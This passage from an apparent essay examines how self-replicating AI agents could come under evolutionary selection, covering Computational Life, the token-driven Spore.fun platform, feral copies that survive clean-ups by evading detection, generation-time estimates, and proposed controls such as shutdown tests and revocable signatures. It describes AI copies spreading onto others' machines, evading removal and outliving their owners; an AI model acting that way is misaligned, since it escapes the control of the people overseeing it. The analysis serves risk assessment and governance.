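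The researchers set no measure of fitness, and replicators arose even without random mutations because the programs created variation by changing one another. Places were scarce because their number was fixed, and each new copy destroyed whatever had occupied its place. In a population of 100,000 programs that all meet a random partner once a round, a single replicator that always overwrites its partner would take over in a little more than twenty rounds. After replicators appeared, behaviour in the experiments became increasingly complex.

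Earlier researchers had reached parts of this result. The computer scientist John Koza used random search to find self-replicating programs, which he then evolved further. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares *Computational Life* with the much older work of Nils Barricelli, in which replicating structures also emerged from simple elements without anyone designing them. It notes that the interpreter in *Computational Life*, the software that runs the programs, stayed fixed.

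That limits how far the result applies to AI agents. The programs never had to find a machine, pay for electricity or stay hidden, because the interpreter ran whatever was in memory. They were also tiny. Random encounters would not assemble a language model with billions of parameters, but people have already built the models that AI agents run on. Selection needs no goal or judge once programs that differ copy themselves into limited space, and that part of the result does apply to AI agents.

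### Spore.fun and the price of a token

Some experimenters have tried to give programs a real economy. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its makers ran in 2022 on a test version of Ethereum, a ledger shared by many computers. They wanted to create agents that live for themselves rather than serve people as tools. They reported that the system worked well, but coins on a test network have no market value, so the trial could not show whether such a program would earn enough to cover its expenses.

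Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network developed in 2024, used real money. Each AI agent had its own token, a digital coin that people could buy and sell. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could "give birth" to two child agents when the total value of its tokens reached $500,000. People who held the parent's tokens voted on proposals for the children's characteristics and purpose. The design was meant to eliminate agents that did badly.

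An agent's reproduction therefore depended on what traders would pay for its token, not on income from its work. If an agent has issued a billion tokens and somebody buys a few dollars' worth at $0.0005 each, the whole supply is nominally worth $500,000, although almost no money has changed hands. A trader may buy a token because the agent is useful, because it is amusing, or because other traders seem likely to buy it next. The selection favoured agents that attracted speculation, regardless of their other abilities.

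Boudry and Friederich ask who controls reproduction, and the answer for Spore.fun is mixed. People chose the children's traits by voting, as breeders do. But no single breeder decided which agents had children, and the traders whose purchases triggered a birth might have been thinking only of profit. This is closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to deliberate breeding or blind selection. A diagram from 2024 shows three generations of breeding. If the first agent and each of its offspring had reproduced once, with two children each time, the family would have had seven members, far too few for cumulative selection to do much.

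An example from the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey is useful for thinking about what the platform contributed. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a pond in which bacteria form mats around separate reeds. The mats cannot reproduce as mats. But when one collapses, cells from another drift over and start a new mat on the empty reed, so the spacing of the reeds is enough to give mats offspring that resemble them. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

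Spore.fun was a scaffold for AI agents because its rules provided for their reproduction. An AI system that cannot replicate by itself may therefore still come under selection if a platform automatically copies successful agents. Tests of an agent's own abilities alone would not detect this.

The table compares Spore.fun with the other systems on the four conditions. It includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agents that rewrote themselves under tests chosen by humans.

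| System | Running copies | Computing | Heritable variation | Unequal survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype worm, 2026 | Yes, with supplied tools | Taken from other people's machines | None described | No inherited differences to act on |
| Tierra | Yes | Supplied by the experimenter | Yes | Yes, through copying speed and the reaper |
| *Computational Life* | Yes, once replicators arose | Supplied by the experimenters | Yes | Yes, through overwriting |
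| Darwin Gödel Machine | Made by the system's own loop | Supplied by the experimenters | Yes | Yes, through test scores |
| Spore.fun | Made under the platform's rules | Meant to come from tokens | Yes, through votes | Yes, through token prices |

None of them combines all four without help. The systems that evolved most freely had free computing, and the worm that found its own computing did not evolve. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong's 2025 case study of Spore.fun describes its agents as "sovereign", but the agents still depended on people to buy their tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers a less deliberate way for agents to lose their owners, in which they keep running after the people they worked for die.

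### Attempts to remove a feral population

Müller and colleagues argue that trying to eradicate evolving AI would make it harder to eradicate. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say any control method that is less than 100% efficient selects for the ability to evade it, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Boudry agrees and adds that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

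Suppose there are ten million feral copies, and a thousand of them have a trait that helps them avoid detection. Each clean-up removes half of the copies with the trait and 99% of the rest, and no copies multiply between clean-ups.

| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,999,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| After one clean-up | 99,990 | 500 | 0.5% |
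| After two | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| After three | 10 | 125 | 93% |

Three clean-ups have removed all but 135 of the ten million copies. If the survivors now multiply, the next clean-up will remove only slightly more than half of the new population. The share is this low only because some of the original copies had a heritable advantage. If all ten million had been identical, the same method would leave about 10 after three clean-ups and probably none after a fourth. Eradication is therefore much more likely to succeed before the copies have had time to diverge.

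How people choose what to remove also matters. Rainey reports an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the communities and let each of the others found two new ones. In one version they kept the communities with the most even mixture, and in the other they chose at random. After 35 rounds, the randomly chosen communities had all turned green, because green cells grew faster, while those chosen for evenness had stayed mixed.

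Random removal did not preserve the mixture, and the cells continued to compete. Likewise, if feral copies disappeared at random, because of power cuts or expired accounts, their removal would not favour evasion, though copies that multiplied faster would still become more common. A security tool that searches for known signs of infection would favour evasion, because it removes only the copies that show those signs.

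Boudry still expects a standoff, as with computer viruses. He points out that some viruses already alter their own code to avoid recognition, yet defenders have caught up long before any virus infected every computer. He thinks a feral AI would threaten human existence only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

People have made most improvements in malware, writing a new version after defenders blocked the old one, so decades of stalemate show that defenders can keep pace with human authors. They have not yet faced a worm that works out its own next version. But defenders can use the same AI models, and they can send a fix to millions of machines at once. A discovery by one feral copy reaches only its descendants, unless copies share what they learn. OpenAI's agents did exchange tens of thousands of messages during the attack on Hugging Face.

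Boudry also observes in *What Does AI Want?* that viruses often become less lethal over time. Whether feral AI would become milder depends partly on how scarce vulnerable machines are. Suppose a greedy type tries to copy itself to ten machines a day but uses so much of its host's capacity that the owner removes it after two days, while a quiet type tries one machine a day and lasts sixty days. The greedy type spreads much faster while vulnerable machines are plentiful. But each greedy copy tries only twenty machines before it is removed, so the type dies out if fewer than one in twenty are vulnerable. Each quiet copy tries sixty, so the quiet type can persist after the greedy one has vanished, as long as at least one machine in sixty is vulnerable.

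A quiet copy bothers its host less, but it is also harder to find. Selection for this kind of mildness would not stop a copy from stealing data or helping a criminal, as long as the machine's owner noticed nothing.

### How many generations harmful traits would need

Boudry estimated that a desire for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, but in a later essay he writes of what self-replicating machinery can do "given a few million generations". Müller and colleagues give no number. In their reply, they say that people should speculate about the timescale with restrained confidence, because AI development is secretive and could accelerate itself.

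The answer depends heavily on whether the harmful trait already exists. If its carriers leave $1+s$ copies for every copy that others leave, the odds of finding the trait grow by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. A trait that starts in one copy out of 10,000 reaches half the population after

$$t = \frac{\ln 9999}{\ln(1+s)}$$

generations.

| Advantage of the carriers | Generations to reach half the population |
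|---|---|
| 3% more copies | 312 |
| 20% more copies | 51 |
| Twice as many copies | 13 |
| Fifty times as many, as in the clean-up example | between 2 and 3 |

A trait that already exists and strongly helps a copy to spread needs very few generations to become common, and an agent may have such a trait from its training. Boudry's thousands of generations are more plausible for a complex set of traits that has to arise by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and one new copy in a million has a helpful change. One such change then appears every 100 generations on average. If it gives a 3% advantage, it has only about a 6% chance of spreading, so a change that lasts takes roughly 1,700 generations to appear and some 300 more to become common. Ten such changes, one after another, would take about 20,000 generations.

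Those generations would take about 55 years at one a day, and a little over two years at one an hour. A million hourly generations would take 114 years. No system that has to find and secure a new machine each time could match Hendrycks's generations of a few seconds.

Design could remove most of the wait for helpful changes. Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", according to HUN-REN, the research network that includes Szathmáry's institute. If agents could produce every helpful change on demand, the ten changes would need only about 3,000 generations, nearly all of which would be the time they take to spread. But an agent that can do this is mostly learning and planning, and it might give the improvement to all its copies without waiting for selection.

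Rainey describes a much slower route, in which AI passes from parents to children. If children received AI devices loaded with the algorithms of their parents' devices, and the combination of person and device affected how many children people had, selection could act on the two together. Unlike selection on feral copies, this would tend to align their interests. Rainey thinks such a process could begin very soon, and worries that somebody might manipulate it. But 35 human generations take nearly a thousand years, whereas Rainey's bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days.

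### Measuring when a system can evolve

Müller and colleagues want people to keep centralised control of AI reproduction, which according to HUN-REN has to be "absolute and complete". That follows from their argument about imperfect eradication, but nobody can apply such control to open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Rana and Singh make a more modest proposal to identify and control the systems that are close to being able to evolve. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

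They think current rules on AI could miss the change from a single program that its developer updates now and then to a population of agents that persist, vary and undergo selection. Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run. It would score high on variation and lasting change, two of the five properties they want assessors to examine, even though it doesn't copy itself.

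They would also make the release of a powerful agent depend on several conditions:

- It cannot obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature, and people can revoke it.
- It runs in an isolated environment, and an independent system logs its risky actions.
- It passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

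These are good precautions, but none of them sets a number. The rule on cloud computing treats an agent as either able or unable to obtain it alone, whereas success rates in the published tests rise gradually. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closer to a scale. It placed AI agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication in 2025 and proposed an early-warning threshold, with a red line beyond it for unauthorised replication that causes widespread disruption to digital infrastructure. Unless assessors can reproduce that disruption in a realistic simulation, they could identify a breach of the red line only after the damage had happened. The framework recommends such simulations, along with a final judgement by human experts.

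The reproduction number would be a natural quantity to measure, with 1 as the obvious threshold, but a value below 1 would not be enough to ensure safety. If 1,000 copies escape and each leaves 0.9 new copies on average, the outbreak will end after about 9,000 new copies. If one new copy in 10,000 has an inherited change that raises its own reproduction number above 1, there is a 59% chance that at least one such copy appears before the outbreak ends. At 0.5 new copies each, the outbreak produces only about 1,000 new copies and the chance falls to about 10%, while exact copying would reduce it to zero.

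An assessor therefore has to consider replication and heritable variation together, as Rana and Singh do in their five properties, and the safe limit for one depends on the other. Tests exist for replication, and the lineage records Rana and Singh want from developers could be used to measure variation. Revocable signatures would also reduce how long an escaped copy could run, if the copy still checked them. But someone who modifies an open-weight model can remove the check, and many developers have already dropped the much lighter obligations in Gemma's licence.
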